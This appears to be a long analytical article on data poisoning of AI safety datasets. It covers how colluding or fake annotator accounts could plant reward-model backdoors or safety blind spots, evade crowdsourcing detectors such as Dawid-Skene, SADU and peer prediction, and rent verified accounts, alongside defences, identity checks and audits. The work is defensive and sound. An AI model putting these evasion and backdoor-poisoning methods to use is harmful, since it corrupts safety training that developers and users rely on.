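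Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many additional ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median quality scores if the attacker used viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached, and for 10.7% if the attacker could use the full range of viewpoints. No note that the system already classed as unhelpful could cross the threshold with fewer than ten.

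They estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, which covers ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month and ten votes at five cents each. The estimate leaves out the ratings that establish the accounts' viewpoints. At five cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of the ten accounts would add $50, though the attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes.

The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, checks how a note scores without its most active raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The simulated accounts could easily meet the last requirement, but an attacker who reused them on many notes would be easier to detect. A note that becomes public also attracts more ratings, which may bring its score back below the threshold.

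In response to the study, X added a check that uses ratings it requests from selected contributors. If a note scores much better among all raters than among those contributors, X does not display it. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1% of users to rate each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. They know the system well but have an interest in presenting its defences favourably.

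### From rankings to safety labels

Attackers on Arena spend much of their effort identifying the models. Hiding the models' names gives safety data little protection, however, because anyone can read two answers and see which one helps with a crime, without a classifier.

The small number of votes needed to change a ranking also does not directly indicate how many would be needed to harm a reward model. Suppose two models have split 1,000 direct votes 501 to 499. Reversing two votes swaps their places but changes the Bradley-Terry gap by 0.008 points. A reward model trained on data with the same small change would behave almost exactly as before. Reward models learn from the size of the gaps, so the number of places a model gains is a poor measure of harm to training.

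Strategic prompting is more relevant because many red-team contributors write their own prompts. A group could make one developer's model look safer than its competitors by filling a dataset with attacks that the model resists, even if the group labeled every answer honestly. Fleisig and colleagues point out that strategically chosen prompts can also bias later tests that reuse them. Limiting the weight of each topic would help, and would also have reduced the influence of the repeated insult template in Anthropic's red-team data.

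Random assignment can also protect safety datasets. X had to add it to a system where people choose what to rate, but a developer that pays annotators can assign comparisons at random from the start. An attacker with 1% of the accounts would then label about 1% of the comparisons on any subject. This protection is lost if the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, as in Anthropic's 2022 project.

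Requiring agreement between opposed groups would be harder to adopt. It could stop a one-sided campaign to mark harmful answers as safe, and developers could estimate the viewpoints of annotators who label hundreds of pairs. But X can leave a disputed note unpublished, whereas a chatbot has to give some answer to a disputed request. If a developer dropped every disputed comparison, the reward model would have no direct guidance on the questions where people's ideas of harm differ most.

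Fleisig and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, their attacks needed a roughly constant share of false labels rather than a constant number. This fits the theoretical bounds for attacks that honest data counteract. It provides little evidence about backdoors, which honest data barely counteract.

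## Tests of methods for detecting fraudulent and colluding contributors

A developer who cannot tell who controls an account can still analyze its answers. Most methods for doing this are meant to catch careless or random work. Coalitions are harder to catch because many methods treat agreement between accounts as a sign of quality, and a coalition can produce as much agreement as it likes.

### Several labels for each item

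The simplest safeguard is redundancy, in which several accounts label each item and the developer keeps the majority label. Suppose the developer draws three accounts at random from a large pool, and a coalition holds a share s of the accounts. The coalition then has a majority on the item with this probability:

P = 3s²(1 − s) + s³

The first term covers draws with exactly two coalition members, and the second covers draws with three. Five labels per item give better protection but cost 67% more to collect:

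| Coalition's share of accounts | Items it controls, three labels each | Items it controls, five labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

These figures leave out items on which honest raters disagree and one coalition member casts the deciding vote. If 75% of honest raters prefer the safe answer, the majority vote of three raters favours the harmful answer on 15.6% of items without a coalition and on 24.8% with a 10% coalition. The coalition adds about nine harmful labels per hundred items, although its members form a majority of the raters on fewer than three.

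Random assignment no longer protects labels when attackers can choose their items. Ten accounts in a pool of 1,000 would control about 0.03% of items under random assignment. If workers pick tasks from a list, two of the ten can take the same item and decide its label. For a subject with 100 prompts, they could decide every label by submitting 200 labels. Random assignment also helps less when few accounts are eligible. If only 15 accounts can label Hungarian prompts and a coalition holds five of them, it controls 24% of those items.

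Bai and colleagues vetted workers by their writing and did not filter them by agreement. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, they hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

### Weighting contributors by estimated accuracy

Majority voting counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method, named after two statisticians, estimates each worker's accuracy and the correct labels together. It usually starts from the majority labels and works out how often each worker chose each option when the estimated answer was A or B. It then infers the labels again, giving more weight to workers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. With two options and equally common errors on each, a worker with accuracy a gets this weight:

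weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and can outvote five workers who are right 60% of the time. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero. A lone saboteur who reverses every label gets a negative weight, so the method flips their answers and may even get useful information from them.

Colluders can exploit this weighting. Suppose three colluders submit the same random answer to each two-option question, and two honest workers answer the same questions with 80% accuracy. The colluders win every vote in the first round, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. The honest workers match these random answers about half the time, so their estimated accuracy is about 50% and their weight is about zero. Later rounds don't correct the error because the colluders still win every vote.

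Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 2,000 four-option tasks with a group of three colluders and five workers per task. A version of Dawid-Skene that first removed suspected collusion was 13.4% more accurate than majority voting on average and 22.3% more accurate than ordinary Dawid-Skene, which therefore did worse than majority voting.

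Another comparison of methods under deliberate manipulation had a different result. According to *RobustFed* (2021), it found that neural networks and probabilistic models (such as Dawid-Skene) were generally more robust on two-option tasks. The difference may depend on whether honest workers or a coalition dominated the first estimate, since weighting amplifies the influence of the dominant group.

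An attacker can also earn a high weight by labeling most items honestly. For example, a contributor might normally match the accepted label 90% of the time but reverse their answers on one subject, which accounts for 20 of their 1,000 labels. Their measured accuracy would fall only to 88.4%, and they would keep 92% of their weight.

CRH, a similar method for numerical ratings, gives each worker a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of everyone's total error to that worker's own error. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked CRH in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, using a dataset in which 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When 10% of workers were malicious, the average error on the attacked documents rose to 93.69. The study's formula uses squared distance, so this figure would correspond to a typical shift of about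 ten points.

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences, and both substantially reduced the errors. One removes workers with a suspicious influence on the result. The other splits an item's raters into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. But with five groups, three colluding accounts can shift the median if they land in different groups.

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four weighting methods. One of them, CRH, has a small safety margin against a single fake account but none against a coalition. Under another, a coalition's total weight grows in proportion to its number of accounts.

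### Gold questions and reputation scores

Gold questions let the developer check contributors against answers that a coalition cannot set by voting. Suppose each contributor must answer at least eight of ten two-option gold questions correctly. A careful worker who gets each one right 95% of the time has a 98.9% chance of passing, and a random clicker has a 5.5% chance. But if someone runs 20 random-clicking accounts, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.

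Colluders can share the gold questions they recognise instead of relying on luck to pass them. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes an attack scheme against such questions. Saboteurs may not need a scheme, because a contributor who wants to change answers about a single drug can answer every gold question honestly unless one concerns that drug.

A reputation score summarises a contributor's past performance, such as the share of gold questions they passed or of tasks that clients accepted. A high score can give access to better-paid work or more influence over the final labels, so an attacker has a reason to work honestly at first. If a contributor submits 1,000 labels with 95% accuracy and then 50 deliberately false ones, their lifetime score falls only to 90.5%, even if the developer can check every label.

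A score based on the latest 100 labels would fall to about 48%. But the developer usually knows the correct answers for only a few of those labels. If five of them are gold questions, an honest worker with 95% accuracy has a 23% chance of missing at least one, so a rule that allowed no misses would punish many honest workers. In 2018, Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues proposed continually tracking workers' reliability using both gold questions and consistency with peers. This should help against individuals whose work changes, but members of a coalition can appear consistent by agreeing with one another.

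### Monitoring raters when there is no correct answer

An image either contains a duck or it doesn't, but two careful people can disagree about which chatbot answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse how this affects attempts to monitor preference annotators. They assume that an annotator considers a share η of the items carefully and labels the rest at random. If an expert labels the same items, the two agree with this probability:

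P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly and consistently careful annotators and experts favor the same answers. If each prefers the same answer to an item 75% of the time, c is 0.25. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees with the expert 60% of the time.

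It would take about 4,100 checked labels to tell those two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The same comparison would take about 60 in an image task where careful people choose the correct label 99% of the time. If experts had to check thousands of preference labels per annotator, they could do the annotation themselves instead.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of checks any method would need, even one that knows how the whole population would vote. On three of four public preference datasets, a reasonably reliable judgement required 100 to 500 labels per annotator. It required far fewer on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner.

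One proposed method is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they make the same choice both times. This avoids penalising someone for having unusual tastes. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart. However, a saboteur who consistently prefers harmful answers will also pass, and so will a worker who copies a chatbot that gives stable answers.

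Gold questions can still work for preferences if nearly everyone would agree on the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. Among the model's highest-confidence 10% of pairs, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets.

A test on 90 Prolific workers compared realistic check questions, built from pairs with a clear answer, with obvious checks such as an instruction to select the first option. Accuracy on the remaining items differed more between workers who passed every check and those who missed at least one when the checks were realistic. This is useful evidence about attention, but pairs with a clear answer reveal little about how someone judges contested ones, so a coalition that attacks only contested subjects would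 pass.

Both papers also study pay. If annotators receive a bonus for passing a test, those who want to save effort will work just well enough to pass. More checks let them aim closer to the pass mark, which wastes much of the extra accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that pay in proportion to measured quality works better as checks accumulate. Quadrupling the checks cuts the developer's loss, compared with perfect monitoring, to about a quarter under proportional pay but only to slightly less than half under a bonus. These schemes give cheats who want money a reason to work carefully, but they don't deter saboteurs, who may put in plenty of effort anyway.

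*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking unpaid users by showing them answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and giving more weight to users who usually prefer the better model's answers. In safety data, though, the more capable model may also give the more dangerous answer. An attacker could also vote sensibly on everything except the target subject.

Developers may also fail to notice bad labels after training. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the usual accuracy measure, how often a reward model picks the preferred answer, did not reveal label corruption. Statistical tests detected 10% corruption with several reward models and 20% with a single model. They need either several trained models or a clean reference, and even a successful test would not identify the contributors responsible.

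### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores contributors without needing correct answers, by measuring how informative their answers are about one another's. Counting agreement alone would reward people who always chose the first answer. The correlated agreement method therefore adds a point when two people give the same answer to the same question and subtracts a point when their answers to two different questions match. People who always choose the first answer gain and lose equally, so they score zero.

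Workers who copy a chatbot defeat this method, because their answers vary from question to question but still agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by having the developer also ask a chatbot the questions, then compare workers' answers only across questions that the chatbot gave the same label.

Suppose the chatbot chose answer A on 200 questions. Careful raters choose A 90% of the time on half of these and 10% on the other half. Two careful raters' answers match 82% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so their score is the difference, 0.32. A worker who copied the chatbot chose A every time, so that worker's answers match a careful rater's 50% of the time in both comparisons, for a score of zero.

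Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with five language models, adding simulated cheats to two datasets of subjective labels. After accounting for the developer's chatbot, they found that human answers were still more strongly correlated with one another than chatbot answers were, provided the cheats and the developer used the same model. Of the methods compared, theirs gave the most robust results on crowds that mixed different kinds of workers.

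The test covered workers who answer some questions honestly and guess or copy on others. Workers who first form an honest opinion and then decide whether to report it are harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting every such strategy may require many checks against known answers.

A coalition can also create correlations that cannot be explained by any public chatbot. If its members share a secret list of random answers, two members always give the same answer to the same question and match half the time on different questions. They therefore score 0.5 with each other, which is more than careful raters score, but zero with honest peers. If the developer picks peers at random, members earn as much as careful raters once they hold about 39% of the accounts. A coalition of any size can earn nearly full marks if it answers honestly except on a target subject.

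In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. They proved that honesty is the best response to honest peers if all participants share the same expectations about how answers are distributed. When expectations differ, an approximate guarantee still holds for a large pool of participants and evaluators drawn independently from the same population. A Sybil attacker violates the independence condition, because 50 accounts with one owner all reflect the same point of view.

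### Similar answers and reused accounts

Accounts that agree too closely may be colluding. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents SADU, a detector that looks for such agreement. It first compares every pair of workers, adding a point for each matching answer and subtracting one for each mismatch. It then averages the result and shrinks it towards zero if the workers share few questions. At the recommended setting, it multiplies the average by 0.13 for one shared question and by 0.37 for three.

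SADU then merges the most similar workers into groups. It stops when the similarity between the remaining groups is no higher than expected between a Sybil group and a normal one, plus a small margin. Finally, it pools each group's answers to a few gold questions to judge the group as a whole, so the developer needs fewer gold questions per account.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with five workers, three of them fake. Majority voting credits one fake worker with six correct answers when only one of that worker's answers was correct, and credits an honest worker with two when six were correct.

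Another simulation had 100 workers, 60% of them fake. The fake accounts gave the same answer, except that they deviated at random 10% of the time. On questions with two options, SADU flagged 83% of the fake accounts, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were fake. Removing the flagged accounts raised the accuracy of the final answers from 51% to 85%. SADU did better when questions had more options, because workers agreed by chance less often, but worse when fake accounts were a small share of the pool.

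Preference labelling usually offers two options, and safety developers would want to detect coalitions much smaller than 60%. Yuan and colleagues also limited their study to questions with one correct answer and excluded attackers who adapt to the detector. A coalition could answer independently on ordinary items and coordinate on a few. Its accounts would then resemble those of honest workers and could pass the gold questions even if SADU grouped them.

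Chen and colleagues tried to separate collusion from honest agreement with a method that removes a repeated set of answers, infers the answers again and measures how much the spread of workers' apparent accuracy changes. A large change suggests collusion. In a real dataset of website ratings, they found 21 groups with repeated answers and classed 11 as suspicious. Removing those 11 improved the accuracy of the final labels, although nobody knew whether the workers had colluded. Another method, based only on similarity, removed many normal answers and produced the least accurate labels.

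If two honest people each choose the common answer to two-option questions 90% of the time, they have about a 14% chance of agreeing on all ten items they share. Among 100 such workers who all labelled the same ten items, about 680 of the 4,950 pairs would give identical answers.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares the distribution of an item's ratings during some period with a reference distribution, without considering who submitted them. The method subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce, so the score averages zero when nothing unusual has happened. It then adds the score to the running total of each account that took part. Accounts that repeatedly take part in distorted periods build up high totals, while honest participants get only a few high scores by chance.

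Guo and colleagues added simulated coalitions to historical Amazon reviews and measured how often their method ranked a randomly chosen manipulating account above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50%. The score rose from 50.0% to 79.7% as they assigned the same manipulated reviews to accounts that took part more often. It was 74.4% when the comparison accounts had the same activity but untouched ratings, so the method was not simply flagging busy reviewers. Combining the method with evidence that accounts repeatedly act together gave a score of 87.4%, compared with 75.0% for the better of the two signals alone.

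The method cannot identify the accounts behind a one-off attack, even if it detects the distorted ratings. It also fails when attackers discard each identity after use or when the platform cannot link an identity's separate contributions. If extra accounts are easy to get, a saboteur who needs only a few hundred labels could spread them over accounts that each contribute once. The method also needs a reliable picture of normal ratings, which is hard to get for preference data because a new red-team prompt has no rating history. A developer might compare ratings by subject instead, but opinions on a subject can change without manipulation.

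### Separating helpful users from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) ran the best-known test on a deployed chatbot's conversations. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they studied how a chatbot could learn from the public when some users ("trolls") taught it bad behaviour. They built a benchmark, SafetyMix, from messages that crowd workers had already labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user, made half the users trolls and trained a safety classifier on 200 messages.

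Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. "Safe trolls" marked everything as safe. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them as safe, which is close to deliberately creating a blind spot in safety data.

The researchers trained several classifiers on part of the data and compared their predictions with users' labels on the rest. One method removed individual messages when the prediction and label disagreed. Another removed all the messages from users with too many disagreements. A combined method removed the worst users and then the remaining suspicious messages. The table shows the final classifier's error rate:

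| Training method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method closed most of the gap to perfect removal because it used each user's other messages as evidence. However, 46% of the messages it removed were not troll examples.

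Every removal method made the gaslight attack worse. Ju and colleagues suspect that the classifiers struggled because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages, and because the false labels were all wrong in the same way. A coalition that controls the labels on a rare subject in a preference dataset would create the same conditions.

Ju and colleagues then examined 527 messages from 81 public conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. Three crowd workers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was a good response. Combining each message's score with the same user's average score detected bad messages better than scoring each message separately. The workers were mostly judging whether writing was rude, irrelevant or nonsensical, so the test provides little evidence about detecting planted labels. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that Meta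 planned to use such methods to filter data for continual learning.

The advantage of judging users rather than individual messages depends on seeing several messages from each user. If a troll sent one message from each of ten accounts, the developer would have to judge each message on its own.

### False alarms against honest minorities

All these methods can misclassify an honest minority as a colluding group. People whose shared religion, nationality or profession gives them an unusual view of harm may fail gold questions, get low Dawid-Skene weights and form a cluster that resembles collusion.

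Removing raters who sincerely disagree with the majority changes what the model learns. Suppose 80% of raters choose the safer answer 85% of the time, and the other 20% sincerely choose it 30% of the time. The pool then chooses it 74% of the time, giving a reward gap of 1.05 points. Without the minority, the gap is 1.73, so the model learns a much stronger preference than the full pool holds. If the 20% were instead saboteurs who always chose the harmful answer, removing them would correctly restore the gap from 0.75 to 1.73. The developer could not tell from the labels on this type of request whether the minority was sincere.

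As with tests for AI agents, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when fake accounts are rare. In Yuan and colleagues' two-option simulation, SADU flagged about 24% of the honest workers. If its error rates stayed the same in a pool of 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fake, it would flag about 42 fake accounts and about 225 honest ones. A developer who removed every flagged account would lose nearly a quarter of the honest raters, and probably a larger share of those with unusual views.

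Filtering out inconsistent annotators has a similar drawback. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned systematically in a particular direction, so removing these annotators does more than reduce random noise. The filter could also remove people who find a question difficult while keeping a coalition that answers it confidently.

When a method flags a group of raters, a developer can collect more evidence instead of deleting their labels. For example, the developer can give the disputed items to new raters drawn at random from the same backgrounds as the flagged group. If the new raters disagree with the majority in the same way, the disagreement is probably genuine. If they don't, the flagged accounts share something other than their background, and the developer has a better reason to investigate who controls them.

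## Identity checks, contribution limits and audits in practice

Labels alone rarely show who controls an account, so annotation companies check contributors' identities. Developers can also limit how much each account contributes and audit the data afterwards. Companies describe their identity checks in some detail but publish little evidence of how well the checks work. The effect of a contribution limit is easier to judge because it can mostly be calculated.

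### What companies say they check

According to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about one person in 14 gets in. Applicants submit a government document and a live video selfie. Prolific also compares internet addresses to find people with several accounts. Later, it asks members for short face scans between studies, some at random times, and sets a strict time limit. If a member misses the deadline, Prolific freezes the account until they repeat the entry process.

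Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, allows similar checks. Scale AI and its contractor Persona may collect identity documents, selfies, video and face measurements when a contributor signs up and at regular intervals afterwards. The policy also covers IP addresses and device identifiers. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, mentioned proof of identity only "in certain instances" and had no provision on face measurements. The 2025 policy does not specify how often Scale AI carries out its checks.

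On some projects, Scale AI also monitors contributors' screens. Popular AI reports that, under a company notice from August 2026, a tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough.

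Companies also pay reviewers to check other people's work. Cox describes reviewers on OpenAI projects who look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation and very fast completion. According to one contractor, when reviewers post an example in a chat channel and ask whether AI wrote it, the reply is usually yes. Nobody in these discussions knows whether that is correct, so the discussions can't be used to estimate an error rate. These signs also help little when a contractor only has to choose between two answers, because there is no writing to inspect.

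These are stated policies, and there is much less evidence of their measured effects. Prolific reports a 0.1% fraud rate and a 0.01% false acceptance rate for its identity software. False acceptance normally means that the software matched a face to someone else's document, so the 0.01% figure would not include owners who pass the check and then hand over their accounts. Researchers have found far less fraud on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, but the two platforms also differ in how they recruit and how carefully clients review work, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the identity check. The share of accounts that fail a surprise recheck would be more informative.

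### Why a verified account can still be rented out

A document check can establish that a real person with a valid document opened an account, but not who does the work afterwards. If AlgorithmWatch's reporters had finished opening an account for Felix, who recruited account owners on WhatsApp, there would have been no forgery for the software to detect, because the document, face and phone number would all have belonged to a willing accomplice.

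Account sharing is an old practice in gig work. AlgorithmWatch reports that family members sometimes take turns on one account, and that some delivery riders rent their accounts to migrants without legal work or lend them to friends for free. In South America, people have used valuable accounts to pay off debts. A platform that caught every shared account would probably catch many more people who needed an income than saboteurs.

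Surprise face scans make renting an account less convenient, because the owner has to be available. If the owner can respond in time to only half of the scans, the account has a one in 16 chance of passing four of them. But an owner who takes half the earnings has a good reason to keep a phone nearby, and one who always responds will pass every scan. Prolific tells researchers that anyone who managed to create a fake account "would be caught when re-checked later", which is plausible for an account opened with a stolen document but not for one rented from its real owner.

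Checking the worker's face throughout each session would close most of this gap. But it would require filming people at home while they read and write about abuse, and it would not detect an accomplice dictating answers over the phone.

### The privacy dispute over Outlier

Besides limiting lost wages, stronger checks help ensure that a client paying for 200 independent opinions gets them, and that strangers on rented accounts don't see confidential material. Scale AI says it verifies and monitors contributors to prevent fraud, protect confidentiality and pay accurately.

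On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb objects that people must go through invasive biometric verification to earn money on Outlier. The complaints also concern advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices and unanswered requests from workers for their own data, according to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. Two complaints went to Austria's regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. No single authority takes the lead because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU. No regulator had ruled when Rijo wrote.

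*noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Scale AI told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent.

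Scale AI's documents complicate that reply. As Popular AI points out, the screen-monitoring notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as its legal basis. The 2025 privacy policy gives the same basis for identity verification. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless a listed exception applies, and those exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Regulators may therefore have to decide whether contributors consented, and whether they could do so freely when refusing meant losing paid work. Under the screen-monitoring notice, people who refuse can stay on Outlier but cannot work on the monitored projects.

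The security argument covers only some of the practices that noyb complains about. Face scans make it harder to rent out an account, screen images can show someone pasting from a chatbot, and recordings of cursor movements might help expose automated accounts. But Outlier could remove a tracker used only for advertising without making fraud easier.

Storing identity data also creates a risk. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attack affected Mercor and that a hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data. Bindley (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits after the breach, which allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.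 After an investigation, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (teiss) reports that Mercor denies the lawsuits' allegations and that Meta stopped working with the company.

In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor offered the affected experts free credit monitoring, but they can't replace their faces as they could a bank card. Stolen documents and videos could help someone open accounts in their names, so a leak at one annotation company could weaken identity checks at others.

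Deleting the data quickly would reduce this risk. Persona promises in its *Controller Privacy Policy* to delete facial geometry once it has completed a verification, but that policy may not cover its work for Scale AI. Scale AI allows itself to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. However, a company that deletes every face measurement immediately can't check whether a new applicant's face matches an existing account, so it can't catch one person who uses several people's documents.

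Strict checks also exclude people who lack documents, whose faces the software misreads or who do not trust the company with their data. Losing them makes the dataset less representative and can leave determined attackers with a larger share of the pool. If a pool has 95 honest contributors and five saboteurs, and a new check drives away 30 of the honest ones but none of the saboteurs, the saboteurs' share rises from 5% to 7%.

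### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to show that an account belongs to a unique person without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks that someone is real and has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. The identity project World does this check by scanning people's irises. When the person joins a contributor pool, their device produces a cryptographic proof that the credential is valid, along with a code that is always the same for that pool but different for every other service. The pool's operator can refuse a second account with the same code but can't learn the person's name or link the account to their activity elsewhere.

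If the issuer never gives anyone two credentials, the operator can firmly limit each credential to one account. Marta would need five other people's credentials to run the six accounts in the earlier example. A worker banned for spam could not return under a new email address, because the code would be the same. A mistaken ban would be just as hard to escape, so the operator would need a fair appeals process.

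The credential would not guarantee that its holder does the work, since people can sell or lend credentials as they can accounts. Six friends who swap answers would each hold a valid credential. The credential also would not show whether someone is careful, honest or qualified, or whether a chatbot chose their labels.

The guarantee also depends on the issuer, which acts as the trusted agency that Douceur's proof requires and so must itself be trusted. Someone who bribes or hacks the issuer could create any number of fake identities. If an operator accepts credentials from four issuers that do not compare their records, one person can open four accounts. Accepting only one issuer avoids this but excludes anyone that issuer can't or won't enrol.

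### Capping each contributor's share

A developer can also limit how much damage any account can do. Suppose a red-team dataset contains 40,000 conversations and an attacker wants to supply 5% of them, the share that produced a universal backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. That is 2,000 conversations. Without a cap, one very busy account could write them all. If the developer accepts no more than 1% of the dataset, or 400 conversations, from any account, the attacker needs five accounts:

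accounts needed = target share / cap = 5% / 1% = 5

A cap of 0.1% would raise the number of accounts needed from five to 50. One seller quoted AlgorithmWatch's reporters $70 per account, and at that price five accounts would cost $350 and 50 would cost $3,500. At Anthropic's 2022 rates, an attacker would earn $3,000 to $3,800 for 2,000 conversations, which would cover most or all of the cost even under the stricter cap. The cap is much more effective alongside an identity check, because the attacker then has to find and manage other people rather than just open accounts.

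Caps also restrict honest contributors. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of Anthropic's red-team attacks. Under a 1% cap, they could have supplied at most half of the dataset, and the other workers would have had to write about two and a half times as much to keep it the same size. A developer would also lose work from its most experienced contributors, who may be the best at finding new kinds of attack.

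A 1% cap doesn't stop attacks that need less data, such as the one that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model with 0.5%. One account could write all 100 prompts on a rare subject without reaching the limit. A separate cap within each subject would help Tom's competitors, because he could no longer supply most of the data on diet pills. A developer can't set a cap for a secret phrase in advance, but can search for unusual phrases that come mainly from one or two accounts.

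### Separating prompts, labels and training stages

Developers can limit a coalition's control over labels by having different people write the prompts and label the answers. Suppose a coalition holds 5% of the labelling accounts and writes 2,000 prompts containing a secret word. If writers label their own conversations, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, the coalition controls all 2,000 labels. If the developer assigns each pair to one labeller at random, the coalition controls about 100. If three random labellers vote on each pair, the coalition has a majority on only about 15.

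The honest labels on the other pairs also work against the attack. Honest people would label nearly 2,000 prompts that contain the secret word and would mostly prefer the safe answers, so the attack would end up teaching the reward model that the word makes no difference.

Having different people write prompts and label answers gives less protection against attacks that do not depend on false labels. A group that fills a dataset with easy prompts can still leave a blind spot, and a cleverly written prompt may produce a false statement that honest labellers miss. The developer must also pay more people and expose them to disturbing material. In a live conversation, the writer still has to pick an answer to continue, but the developer can use that choice to steer the conversation and train only on labels from other people.

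Using separate data for each training stage can stop an attack even after the reward model has learned a backdoor. If the developer took the PPO prompts from an unrelated source instead of reusing the annotators' prompts, the secret word would probably never appear in them, and the chatbot would have little chance to learn the backdoor. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reinforcement learning stage.

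Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO worked only when they also poisoned the fine-tuning data, which is a reason to prevent anyone from contributing to both stages. Hiring a different annotation company for each stage is not enough, because one person may have accounts with both. Personhood credentials would make this overlap harder to find, since they deliberately give the same person a different code at each service. To detect it, the developer would have to get both companies to accept a shared code for each person on its project, which would somewhat reduce contributors' privacy.

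### Records and random audits

An auditor who finds a bad example needs to know what else the same person submitted. A useful record links each example to an account, a time, the instructions the contributor saw, the model that wrote the answers and anyone who reviewed the work. The record does not need to include the contributor's name. Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* describes a system in which the platform verifies participants and gives researchers only pseudonymous identifiers. A developer could use these identifiers and ask the platform to investigate an account when there is good reason.

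The simplest audit is for trusted staff to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If a share p of the dataset is bad and the staff examine n examples, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad example is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of bad examples | Chance of at least one in a sample of 100 | Chance of at least one in a sample of 500 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
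|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 91.8% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 2,995 |

A developer's staff could read samples this small, but they may not recognise the bad examples. In a sample of 598 with 0.5% bad examples, about three labels would be false. If the staff agreed with honest contributors only as often as Anthropic's researchers did, they would also disagree with about 220 honest labels, and the three false ones might not stand out. If an auditor recognises a bad example only a quarter of the time, the sample has to be about four times as large for the same chance of catching one.

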